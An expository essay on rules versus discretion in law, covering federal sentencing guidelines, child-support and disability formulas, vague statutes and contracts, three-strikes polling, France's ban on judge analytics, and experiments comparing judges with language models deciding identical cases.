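Researchers disagree about whether judges used their new freedom to treat black defendants worse. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) found that black defendants received two months more than comparable white ones after the Booker decision, a 4% increase in average sentence length. Research presented in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) followed cases from arrest onwards, tried to separate the decision's effect from existing trends, and found no evidence that racial disparity had grown. Politics does seem to matter, since *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2017) found that the sentencing gap between similar black and white defendants was larger before Republican-appointed judges than before Democratic-appointed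 ones.

### Discretion moves to prosecutors

Before 1987, a judge who thought a charge was too severe could often offset it with a light sentence. Mandatory guidelines made this much harder, so the prosecutor's choice of charge mattered more. Congress had also begun to pass high minimum sentences, especially for drug crimes. Anderson and colleagues point out that one prosecutor might charge a defendant with an offence carrying at least ten years, while another might charge the same person in a way that leads to five.

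Prosecutors gained power in other ways too. A judge could reward a defendant's cooperation with a sentence below the range only if the prosecutor asked. Judges gave these lower sentences in less than 5% of cases in 1989 and nearly 20% by 1994. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also agreed in plea bargains on the facts that would go into the formula, and sometimes on the range itself. If they left a gun out of the agreed facts, the formula might give a lower range, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether anyone had broken the rules.

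Prosecutors continued to influence sentences after the guidelines became advisory. Yang (2014), the published version of the 2013 paper, found that prosecutors seem to decide whether to use mandatory minimums partly based on which judge has the case, perhaps by replacing the charges after they learn who the judge is. Prosecutors also seek or agree to most sentences below the guideline range. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, about 25% of offenders in fiscal year 2025 received a below-range sentence that the prosecution had sought or agreed to. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's request or agreement in about 19% of cases.

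Discretion moved to prosecutors, as the impossibility explanation predicted, but this supports the explanation less than it seems to, because Congress never tried to bind prosecutors. It wrote severe minimum sentences, let prosecutors decide whom to charge under them, and made a prosecutor's consent the main way to get a lower sentence. Full rules for charging would be very hard to write, since a sensible charge depends on how well the witnesses will testify and on the office's other work. But lawmakers could have reduced prosecutors' power by passing fewer and shorter minimum sentences, so they chose at least some of the shift.

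### The guidelines in 2026

Judges must still calculate the range and consider it before choosing a sentence. In November 2025, the Commission removed the separate step in which judges considered departures, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains. After calculating the range, a judge now decides whether the broader aims in the sentencing statute call for a different sentence.

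Judges already had this freedom when Moon Seals was first sentenced. The prosecution, the probation office and the defence all asked for probation instead of the 33 to 41 months in the table, and the judge agreed, "with severe hesitation". Within days, Moon Seals threatened a former federal official. In hindsight, the sentence in the table would have been better, but one case can't show how often that is true.

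In fiscal year 2025, judges sentenced 51.5% of offenders within the range, up from 41.9% in 2022. Immigration cases make up over a third of the total, and judges stayed within the range in 70% of them, compared with about 40% of all other cases. Immigration cases are common and often alike, and the cost explanation predicts that rules work best for such cases. Drug trafficking is also common, but judges sentenced only 29% of traffickers within the range, partly because nearly a fifth of traffickers got a lower sentence for helping prosecutors.

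The effort of making or applying a rule can't explain why judges sentence outside the range of their own accord. The Commission has already drawn up the table, and judges have to look up the range anyway. Judges who reject the range must think it fits the case badly or value their own judgement for some other reason.

The formula needs maintenance. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission adjusted the penalties for economic crimes for inflation for the first time in over a decade. While the dollar thresholds stayed fixed, inflation could push a fraud of the same real value into a higher offence level, even though no one had decided that fraud deserved more prison time. The Commission also deleted 26 of the 298 specific offence characteristics, the facts that adjust the level for particular crimes, because judges rarely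 used them (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). Both changes were due to take effect in November 2026.

A number can replace a vague word, but someone still needs the authority to choose the number. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after earlier felony convictions. The guidelines call for a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine", which the Commission's commentary defines as one that holds more than 15 rounds. Beaird's magazine held 17. This moved him two rows in the sentencing table, from a range of 51–63 months to 63–78, and the judge imposed 72.

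Beaird argued that a 17-round magazine is ordinary and that the court should not have relied on the commentary. Balls and Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026) describes the Supreme Court argument in October 2026. When Beaird's lawyer suggested comparing the magazine with that of the average gun, Justice Samuel Alito doubted that this could work without some deference to "a policy call by the Sentencing Commission". Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether it was not a "topsy-turvy world where commentary is binding but the guidelines aren't". Hart would have recognised "large" as a word with borderline cases. The Commission settled those cases by picking 15 rounds, but it could have picked 20, and Beaird's sentencing range depended on the choice.

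### Formulas that lasted

American judges once set child support largely as they saw fit. The Family Support Act of 1988 required states to adopt formulas that judges must presume to be correct. Wisconsin's basic formula takes 17% of the paying parent's income for one child and 25% for two, so a parent who earns $4,000 a month owes $680 or $1,000. Most states use a more complicated formula that counts both parents' incomes. A judge can order a different amount but must state on the record why the formula would be unjust or inappropriate in that case. Judges must also decide what counts as income, which is difficult if a parent is self-employed or has just quit a good job.

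The Social Security Administration's disability table is stricter. To decide whether someone is too disabled to work, the agency has to determine whether there are enough jobs the person could still do. It used to rely on vocational experts, who testified case by case. In 1978 it issued a table, known as the grid, that gives the answer from a person's physical capacity, age, education and work experience.

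Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, applied for Social Security disability benefits. An official found that she could still do light work, and under the agency's grid, a person with that capacity and her age, education and experience was not disabled. At 55 she would have qualified. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). In an argument almost identical to Kaplow's case for rules, the Court reasoned that the number of jobs in the national economy doesn't depend on who is applying, so the agency may settle the question once for everybody.

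The grid is conclusive only for people who match its categories. If someone also has a mental illness or severe pain, officials use the grid as a guide and exercise their own judgement. They are not supposed to apply the age limits mechanically to somebody who is a few weeks short of 55. They still have to decide how much a person can lift and how long they can stand, so two officials who interpret the grid the same way can reach different decisions on the same claim.

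Workers' compensation is older than either. In the 1910s, most states stopped making injured workers prove in court that their employer had been careless, and gave them fixed benefits instead. New York's schedule allows 75 weeks of payments for a lost thumb and 244 for a lost hand, at two-thirds of the worker's wage up to a maximum. If the maximum doesn't apply, a violinist and a night watchman who each earned $900 a week both get $600 a week for 75 weeks, or $45,000, for a lost thumb.

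Schedules like this seem to conflict with Calabresi and Bobbitt's idea that societies avoid openly pricing tragedy. Perhaps people can accept a price on a thumb but not on a life, although compensation laws also set death benefits. Back and brain injuries are usually not on the schedule, so officials assess them individually. If a worker has lost only part of the use of a hand, doctors estimate the percentage, and each side may hire a doctor whose estimate favors its case. Many states also let workers sue an employer who injured them deliberately.

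### Why was only one of them loosened?

Constitutional law partly explains why the sentencing guidelines became advisory and the compensation schedules did not. The jury right that *Booker* relied on applies to criminal prosecutions, not to claims for disability benefits. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld New York's compensation law in *New York Central Railroad Co. v. White*, even though the law took injured workers' claims away from juries. If the Constitution had required a jury to decide how much use of a hand each worker had lost, the compensation schedules might have become advisory too. The mandatory guidelines had modestly reduced the sentencing differences they were meant to address, and loss of public support was not why they failed.

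Sentencing is also more like child support than it first appears, because in both a judge today starts with a figure and gives reasons for departing from it. Courts that use algorithms to advise on bail have a similar arrangement. Baron-Evans and Kate Stith argued in 2012 that making the sentencing guidelines advisory had improved the quality and transparency of federal sentencing, and that Congress should not reverse the change. Stith was one of the researchers who had found that the mandatory guidelines made judges' sentences more alike, so she presumably thought that this consistency did not justify the bad sentences that came with it.

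All of these formulas have exceptions, as Hart would have expected, but the exceptions vary a great deal. The disability grid can decide a claim outright, while a federal judge can reject the sentencing range because he or she disagrees with its policy. The limits of foresight alone do not explain that difference.

The subject matter probably explains some of the difference. Wages and ages are easy to measure, and a court can change a child-support order the next year if the formula proves harsh. Blameworthiness is much harder to measure, and a court can't give back a year spent in prison. Under the compensation schedules, both sides also got something in return. Workers gave up the chance of a large verdict for a payment they could count on, and employers paid for more injuries but no longer had to fear juries. Federal judges lost much of their power over sentences in 1987 and got nothing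 comparable in return.

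## Do lawmakers, contracting parties and the public choose vague law on purpose?

Most statutes have nothing like the federal sentencing table. In 2011 and 2012, two law professors interviewed 137 congressional staff, partly to find out why Congress leaves so much of its work vague (Gluck and Bressman 2013, *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*). The staff came from both parties and both chambers, and most were lawyers who draft bills, which members of Congress don't do themselves.

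When the interviewers asked why statutes end up ambiguous, 99% of the staff named the need for consensus, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% lack of time and 91% a desire to let an agency decide. These percentages don't rank the reasons, because nearly everyone accepted each one, and a drafter could truthfully name a reason after seeing it apply to a single bill. But the 91% figure is good evidence that Congress leaves at least some law vague on purpose.

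According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), laws are also sometimes vague because Congress did not anticipate a situation. Interviews are bad at detecting this cause because drafters can't explain why they left open a question that never occurred to them.

### Delegating and failing to agree

Suppose a bill lets airports charge airlines a "reasonable" landing fee. Its sponsors may have picked the word because they trust an agency to work out a fair figure. Or half of them may want $500 and the other half $5,000, with each side hoping to win later, before the agency or a court. In that case, none of them wanted to leave the fee to someone else's discretion. They all wanted a specific number but preferred a vague law to no law.

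The interviews contain evidence of both. One drafter told Gluck and Bressman that ambiguity is sometimes "quite intentional because regulators have the expertise". Another said drafters might use ambiguous language when they can't reach agreement. But disagreement doesn't always make a law vaguer. Some of the staff thought Congress writes more specifically about politically sensitive subjects and can be less precise where people agree. Perhaps a majority spells out a controversial point if it is strong enough to win it, and otherwise settles for vague wording.

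Almost all the staff (99%) said that drafters intend agencies to fill in the details of implementation, but only 28% said the same of major policy questions. Gluck and Bressman acknowledge that these answers may be self-serving, since few people like to admit avoiding hard decisions. One respondent did concede that "sometimes you have to punt".

The congressional staff did not intend for judges to settle the questions they deliberately left open. Gluck and Bressman report that the staff would rather have difficult questions come back to Congress than have courts resolve them. In the second part of the study, Bressman and Gluck describe the staff as communicating mainly with agencies. At the time of the interviews, courts still deferred to agencies on ambiguous statutes under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that 82% of the staff knew by name. *Loper Bright* has since ended that deference, so judges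 now decide some questions that Congress meant to leave to someone else.

Manning (2015) argues that the survey gives no good reason to stop doubting that Congress has intentions. This doubt is long-standing, because several hundred legislators may vote for the same words for different reasons, and many will not have read them. What a drafter intended is at best a clue to what the legislators wanted. This is a fair reason for caution about any claim that Congress chose vagueness, and equally about any claim that it chose precision.

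Lawmakers may choose vagueness deliberately even when society would not. Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations*, accepts that ambiguity can save legislators time, help them compromise and keep a law flexible, but worries that they don't bear the burdens it creates. Robinson proposes giving members of Congress a limited right to interpret their own statutes, so that they do some of this work themselves.

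### When legislatures write detailed laws

Legislators' behaviour may be better evidence than their staff's account of it. In *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan (2002) argue that politicians write more detailed statutes when they disagree with the officials who will carry them out, because detail limits those officials' discretion. A legislature must also be able to write detailed law, and Huber and Shipan take into account conflict between its two chambers and any means it has of controlling policy without a statute.

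Huber and Shipan tested the theory on American state laws about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid changed suddenly in the mid-1990s, so many states legislated on the same basic issue at about the same time. They found that the political and institutional setting significantly affected how legislators designed these laws. Hart's explanation of discretion can't easily account for that, because legislators in every state were writing in the same language about the same programme, and presumably none could predict the future much better than the others.

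Capacity fits the explanation that detailed law takes more work to write, since each page of detail is harder for a legislature with few staff. Conflict with officials suggests that legislators also leave discretion to people they trust and withhold it from people they don't. One of the congressional staff said that in 2008 drafters wrote a new statute for the product safety agency very specifically because they knew the agency had problems. Legislators who do this are choosing who decides, and don't seem to value discretion for its own sake.

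Huber and Shipan measured a statute's detail by its length, which is crude because a long law can be full of vague words like "reasonable". Lavertu, a political scientist who reanalysed data on acts of Congress, found that public attention to an issue predicts delegation far better than conflict between the branches of government does. Both studies are about delegation to agencies, whereas a legislature that delegates to courts can't know which judge will hear a case. Still, the Sentencing Reform Act fits the pattern, since its conservative supporters thought judges too lenient.

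### Why firms promise their "best efforts"

Businesses write many of their own rules in contracts and can pay lawyers to make them precise. Yet they often promise to use their "best efforts" to sell a product, or to do whatever is "commercially reasonable". Triantis (2002), in *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms*, finds this puzzling because vague terms give businesses more to fight about, and people usually assume that businesses want to avoid the cost and risk of a lawsuit.

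In one of the best-known cases, *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeals court held that the brewer Falstaff had broken its promise to use its best efforts to keep sales of Ballantine beer high. Falstaff had bought the Ballantine brands in 1972 and agreed to pay the seller's side 50 cents for every barrel it sold. It later came under new control and cut Ballantine's advertising heavily, and sales collapsed.

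A court can't observe effort directly, so it needs a *proxy*, a fact it can check that stands in for what the parties care about. The contract could have named one, such as spending $1 million a year on advertising. But Falstaff could then have spent the million on useless advertisements, or bought good ones and closed its warehouses. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) explains vague terms as a way to put off choosing the proxy until there is a lawsuit. By then the court knows what went wrong, and can look at the warehouses if they were the problem.

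Putting off the details also saves money, because most contracts never reach court. Suppose negotiating a precise list of duties would cost $50,000, and a lawsuit would cost $100,000 under the list and $400,000 under "best efforts". At a 5% chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost is $55,000 with the list and $20,000 with the vague term. The list is cheaper only if the chance of a lawsuit is more than one in six. This is Kaplow's break-even point, with a probability in place of a number of cases. Scott and Triantis add that parties can make a lawsuit cheaper by agreeing beforehand on who has to prove what, and how convincingly, which makes vague terms more attractive.

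Other scholars are less sure that firms choose vague terms on purpose. Victor Goldberg, quoted in the law review article *Collaborative Intent*, thinks that parties who can't quite define their obligations often use "placeholder language". That may well be true of some contracts, but it is a poor description of company takeovers. The buyer in a takeover can usually withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change", and lawyers leave that clause vague even though they negotiate it harder than almost anything except the price.

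Firms do sometimes choose vague terms deliberately. Scott and Triantis argue that they do this because precision costs too much and because a court with hindsight can pick a better test. A firm that could get a perfect list of duties for free would therefore have no reason to choose vague terms.

### Merchants who prefer strict rules

When firms choose which state's law will govern a contract, as they usually can, they often seem to want less discretion. *The Flight to New York* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2009) found that New York plays much the same role for major contracts that Delaware plays for corporate governance. According to an abstract posted by George (2008), the study looked at 2,882 contracts that companies disclosed to regulators in 2002. Sophisticated parties had probably negotiated these contracts carefully.

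In *Bargains Bicoastal*, Miller (2010) compares New York's contract law with California's. New York courts enforce bargains strictly and seldom rewrite them, while California courts are more willing to change a contract for reasons of fairness, morality or public policy. Miller argues that if well-advised companies choose New York law, they probably value formal rules.

There are other reasons to pick New York. Miller and Eisenberg (2009), in *The Market for Contracts*, show that the state competes for the business. A 1984 statute, for example, lets parties to a contract worth at least $250,000 choose New York law even if the deal has no connection with the state. Lawyers also tend to copy the choice-of-law clause from one deal to the next, so many companies may never have thought about it. And a contract under New York law can still contain vague terms such as "best efforts", and a company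 might want courts to enforce exactly what it signed, including those terms.

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found stronger evidence in trades that have built their own courts. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), she reports that cotton merchants have almost entirely left the public legal system. They write their own trade rules and take disputes to their own arbitrators. In *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (2007), she compares the public courts with a similar system that the National Grain and Feed Association runs for grain merchants.

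Suppose a grain buyer has accepted three deliveries two days late without complaint. The price of grain then falls, and the buyer rejects a fourth delivery that is also two days late. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods in the United States, encourages courts to consider trade customs and the parties' past conduct. A judge might therefore decide that the buyer had relaxed the deadline by accepting the earlier deliveries. Bernstein found that grain arbitrators are reluctant to reason this way and don't let customs or past dealings override the written contract or the trade rules.

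These arbitrators are industry experts who could apply a standard such as "reasonable delay" more cheaply and accurately than a judge could, but they mostly stick to the written rules. Bernstein's explanation, as Gillette (2004) summarises it, is that merchants follow customs to show that they are cooperative, but want a strict reading of the contract to govern their legal relations. This makes sense, because if accepting one late truck could mean losing the right to reject the next, buyers would have a reason to turn the first away. Merchants keep plenty of discretion, and a strict tribunal makes it safer for them to use it generously.

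Some scholars think Bernstein goes too far. *Comment on Bernstein* (2001) objects to calling cotton arbitration "formalistic", and one set of cotton rules does tell arbitrators to look to industry custom to fill gaps. According to Gillette, defenders of the Code reply that Bernstein has shown at most that relying on custom is a mistake under some conditions. Grain and cotton are also unusual because one load of a given grade is much like another and merchants trade them constantly, whereas selling another company's beer for years is a much less uniform task. Kaplow's analysis would therefore predict rules for grain and cotton regardless of how anyone felt about discretion.

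### Three strikes in general and in particular

Voters have less practice than merchants at choosing between rules and discretion, and their answers depend heavily on the question asked. In the 1990s many American states considered "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on people convicted of a third felony. Supporters cited polls in which large majorities approved of the laws.

Applegate, Cullen and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing Public Support for Three-Strikes-and-You're-Out Laws*, tested how firm this approval was. In 1995 they wrote to a random sample of 400 residents of Hamilton County, Ohio, and 237 replied. They asked about a law that would imprison people for life after a third felony conviction. Support was high when they asked one broad question, but much lower when they described specific offenders the law would cover. Respondents were also willing to make exceptions.

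The same person could give both answers because "third felony" brings to mind a violent man who keeps getting out of prison, but the law would also cover someone whose third felony was a minor theft. Like Hart's lawmakers faced with the toy car, these respondents had supported a rule with one kind of case in mind before the researchers showed them the others.

Applegate and colleagues conclude that the public would endorse a law limited to the most serious offenders and applied flexibly. Only the flexibility requires discretion, since a legislature could limit the law to the most serious offenders by writing a narrower rule. We can't tell from the survey whether people would still have wanted exceptions to that narrower rule.

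California voters later faced a similar choice, and 72% of them approved a three-strikes law in 1994. Under it, a third felony, even a minor one, could bring 25 years to life. A paper from the Open Society Foundations reports that national support for mandatory sentences fell from 55% in 1995 to 38% in 2001, and that 69% of Californians in a July 2004 poll favoured a ballot measure to reform the three-strikes law. But voters rejected the measure that November after a late campaign against it, so even a large lead in a poll doesn't reliably predict what people will choose.

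In a 2011 poll, 74% of Californians favoured giving judges and juries more discretion in three-strikes cases, according to San Quentin News' *New poll reflects support for amending three strikes*. This is about as direct as polling evidence on the subject gets. But the pollsters presented discretion as a way to relieve the state's badly overcrowded prisons, so some respondents may just have wanted fewer prisoners.

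The measure that finally passed, in November 2012, mostly changed the rule. It reserved life sentences largely for people whose third felony was serious or violent. In a poll that September, 66% were in favour and 20% against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Californians back change on three strikes, but not on death penalty*. One supporter said the penalty should depend on the crime. A good rule can ensure that, and Californians seem to have been content with a better rule when they were offered one.

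### Voting against the camera

A red-light camera enforces a rule that almost everybody accepts, but without the police officer who might have let a driver off. If people value that officer's discretion, they should dislike the camera even if they like the rule. In a November 2010 referendum, Houston voters narrowly rejected the city's red-light cameras, which triggered $75 penalties for vehicle owners.

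Houston's voters may have opposed red-light cameras because they wanted an officer who could use judgement, or just a smaller chance of being fined. They didn't ask to replace the red-light rule with a standard that would have juries decide who had crossed unreasonably. Opponents of such cameras also complain that cities use them to raise money, and that drivers who brake suddenly to avoid a fine get hit from behind. A vote on cameras alone can't separate these motives. A fairer test would offer voters a choice between cameras and enough police officers to stop the same number of drivers.

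### France bans the comparison of judges

A society can also protect discretion by making it hard to see how officials use it. In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a French lawyer and machine-learning specialist, published an analysis of asylum decisions. Some judges had rejected almost every application and others very few, although the courts assigned cases at random. Benesty also created SupraLegem, a non-profit website where anyone could compare judges.

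In March 2019 France made such comparisons a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. As translated in the ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*, the law forbids reusing the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse or predict their "actual or supposed professional practices". The ban was part of a reform meant to open up the courts by putting their decisions online for free. Anyone may read the decisions, but it is illegal to use them to compare French judges as TRAC compared American federal judges.

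Supporters of the ban wanted to limit forum-shopping, in which litigants look for a court likely to favour them, according to *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, an account by SupraLegem's maker, adds that the justice ministry feared campaigns against individual judges and thought courts would be weaker if people believed outcomes depended on who was judging. Judges also argued that statistics naming them would push their decisions towards the average and so interfere with their independence.

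Random assignment makes it hard to pick a judge within a court, though a litigant might still be able to file in a different one. Judges worry that statistics about their decisions would push them towards the average. That pressure would make similar cases come out more alike, which is what Congress was trying to achieve with the sentencing guidelines. But the worry is reasonable if the average is wrong. If most judges reject asylum claims too quickly, a careful judge will look like an outlier and may start rejecting more. However, the public might learn from the same statistics that most judges are too quick.

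In *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen argue that the main motive for the French law was concern about exposing variation and bias. They also point to a French tradition in which a court speaks with one voice and publishes no dissents. A court that presents every decision as what the law requires has more to lose from a chart comparing its judges than an American court, whose members disagree in public. This explanation is close to Calabresi and Bobbitt's idea that societies hide the choices they find hardest to defend.

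It is less clear that French society made this choice. France could have responded to the asylum figures with clearer criteria for granting asylum, or more appeals, and the ban suggests that somebody cared more about hiding the differences than reducing them. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"* reports that the judges themselves demanded the ban. After they got it, the national council of bar associations asked for similar protection for lawyers.

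## Do rules bind human judges and AI models in experiments?

Replacing a standard with a rule reduces judges' discretion only if they follow the rule. It is hard to tell from court records whether they do, because no two cases have the same facts and most disputes settle before a judge decides them. Researchers have therefore asked judges to decide the same case in a laboratory, changing the law for some judges and the people in the case for others. More recently, they have given the same case files to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write legal decisions.

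### A war-crimes appeal

Momčilo Perišić, the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army, supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave a version of this appeal to 31 American federal judges, who had 55 minutes to decide it. Some received an earlier tribunal decision under which specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The rest received one under which it was necessary, which favoured reversing it. The researchers also replaced Perišić with a fictional officer, either a Croat who regretted the violence and later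 helped to run a reconciliation commission or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned what sort of man the defendant was.

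This is weak evidence that judges ignore rules, because the precedent did not bind them and they could lawfully disagree with it. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, and with 31 judges across four versions of the case, a few unusual judges could change the result. But a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports that when 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal, the precedent's effect was barely detectable and probably smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics.

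In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the original appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant.

### GPT-4o hears the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, running it 25 times on each of the four versions. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was the remorseful Croat, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, whereas 40% of the judges did. Overall, the precedent made a clear difference to GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not.

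Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, but it followed precedent much more often when the precedent favoured conviction. It upheld 49 of 50 convictions in those cases, and still upheld about three-quarters when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, since real appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it mentioned the Croat's work for reconciliation but disregarded it. They also gave it Lon Fuller's story about five fictional judges who disagree over whether trapped cavers committed murder by killing and eating a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse the Croat's conviction. But when they asked it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the case, it upheld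 the conviction every time. Its answers varied with the defendant's character only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar.

Posner and Saran repeated the test fourteen times with other models and settings, and in twelve of these the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. GPT-4o had been given summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full documents were too long for it. In half of the later tests that used the full documents, the defendant's character did affect the decisions, though in one of them the effect was the opposite of that found in the judges. Posner and Saran think their summaries may have left out the relevant details, but this is doubtful because Spamann and Klöhn had put those details in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

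### A car crash under a rule and a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case more typical of an American judge's work than a war-crimes appeal. Beatrice Parker was badly hurt in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A previous judge had already valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges only had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas then capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so she would get $500,000 more under Nebraska law.

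Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a standard tells judges to pick whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. South Dakota's courts had earlier taken this to mean the state where both parties lived. In every version of the case, Parker and Rodgers both lived in one of the two states and crashed in the other, so the rule and the standard gave opposite answers. The researchers also varied which of the two was more likeable, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

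Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, reproduce the judges' choices, which give these figures for how many followed the law:

| | Law required the Kansas cap | Law required full compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wyoming (rule)** | 3 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| **South Dakota (standard)** | 6 of 23 | 16 of 25 | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| **Total** | 9 of 28 (32%) | 23 of 33 (70%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |

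The bottom row shows that judges applied the cap in 32% of cases when the law required it and in 30% (10 of 33) when the law forbade it. As a group, they behaved almost as if they had not looked up the law. The Wyoming judges did better, applying the cap in three of five cases when the law required it and in one of eight when the law forbade it. But there were only 13 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

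Klerman and Spamann were cautious about this comparison and became more so. In a draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported "stronger evidence that rules constrain more than standards" than evidence that the law mattered at all. In their published abstract, Klerman and Spamann (2022) reported "at best weak evidence" for either claim. In a law blog summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) say that the rule may constrain judges more, but that decisions were less predictable than they had expected even under a seemingly clear rule.

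Which party was more likeable made no detectable difference. The judges did seem to care about full compensation, which 69% of them awarded. This preference probably exists outside the laboratory too, since Klerman, in *Bias in Choice of Law*, found some evidence that both federal and state courts favour plaintiffs in real disputes over which state's law governs a vehicle accident.

### GPT-5 makes no errors

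Posner and Saran gave the same file to GPT-5, running it 25 times on each of the eight versions. It reached the answer that Klerman and Spamann had counted as legally correct in all 200 runs, 100 of them under the rule and 100 under the standard. They also found its written opinions clear and accurate. Other models varied widely:

| | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
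| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| *Federal judges* | *52%* |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Some of the weaker models resembled the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick followed the rule more reliably than the standard, and GPT-4o made all 21 of its errors under the standard, each time awarding Parker the full $750,000. GPT-4.1, by contrast, scored 50% because it was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. Apparently, it always applied the law of the state where the parties lived.

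The gap between 100% and 52% exaggerates how much better GPT-5 did. More than three-quarters of the judges happened to get the standard, under which they did worse, whereas Posner and Saran divided GPT-5's runs equally. Weighting the eight versions equally raises the judges' score to 61%. The judges also had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges, so GPT-5's perfect score shows that it could reliably solve eight versions of one problem.

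More seriously, Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer here. A court there may consider where the crash happened and where the parties' relationship was centred, among other things. One judge who chose Kansas noted that the rental, the crash and all of Parker's treatment had taken place there, and thought it trivial that both parties had lived in Nebraska. If the standard allows this, the judge was using discretion granted by law and made no error. The Wyoming rule is therefore the fairer test of whether judges and models follow the law. Under it, 10 of 13 judges and all 100 runs of GPT-5 did so.

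### Law or justice, one at a time

In both studies, the researchers treated departures from the law as something to explain. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examines cases in which the law and justice openly conflict. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

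Suppose a lease lets a landlord evict anyone who pays late, and a tenant pays a day late because she was in hospital. Most people think both the lease and her reason for paying late matter. Katz and Zamir found that human participants balanced such considerations, but AI models did not. When they instructed a model to follow the law, it largely ignored justice in its decision and its reasoning, and when they instructed it to decide by justice, it disregarded the legal rule. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

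Ori Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar difference in how people and GPT-4o handle contracts. When the other party faced real hardship, some people gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

None of these models is new, and better ones may balance law and justice more as people do. But if a model applies whichever value it is told to apply, the person who writes its instructions decides for every tenant how much the hospital should count against the lease. At present, each judge makes that political decision separately. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, so a tenant could at least predict the result.

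### Judges with their own formulas

Judges may be inconsistent as a group even if each one is fairly predictable. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The county once set bail for minor offences by a rigid schedule, which kept poor people in jail because they could not pay. A 2019 settlement ended this and gave magistrates more discretion over the more serious of these cases. After a hearing, they now either release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or demand cash bail.

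Manchanda and colleagues looked for simple formulas that would reproduce each magistrate's decisions. Each formula was a sequence of at most five questions, such as whether the defendant was under 25 and then whether earlier courts had issued warrants for his arrest. The researchers first excluded between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases, which no good formula for that magistrate could explain. Short formulas then matched between 75% and 100% of a magistrate's remaining decisions. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so always predicting refusal would match most of their decisions.

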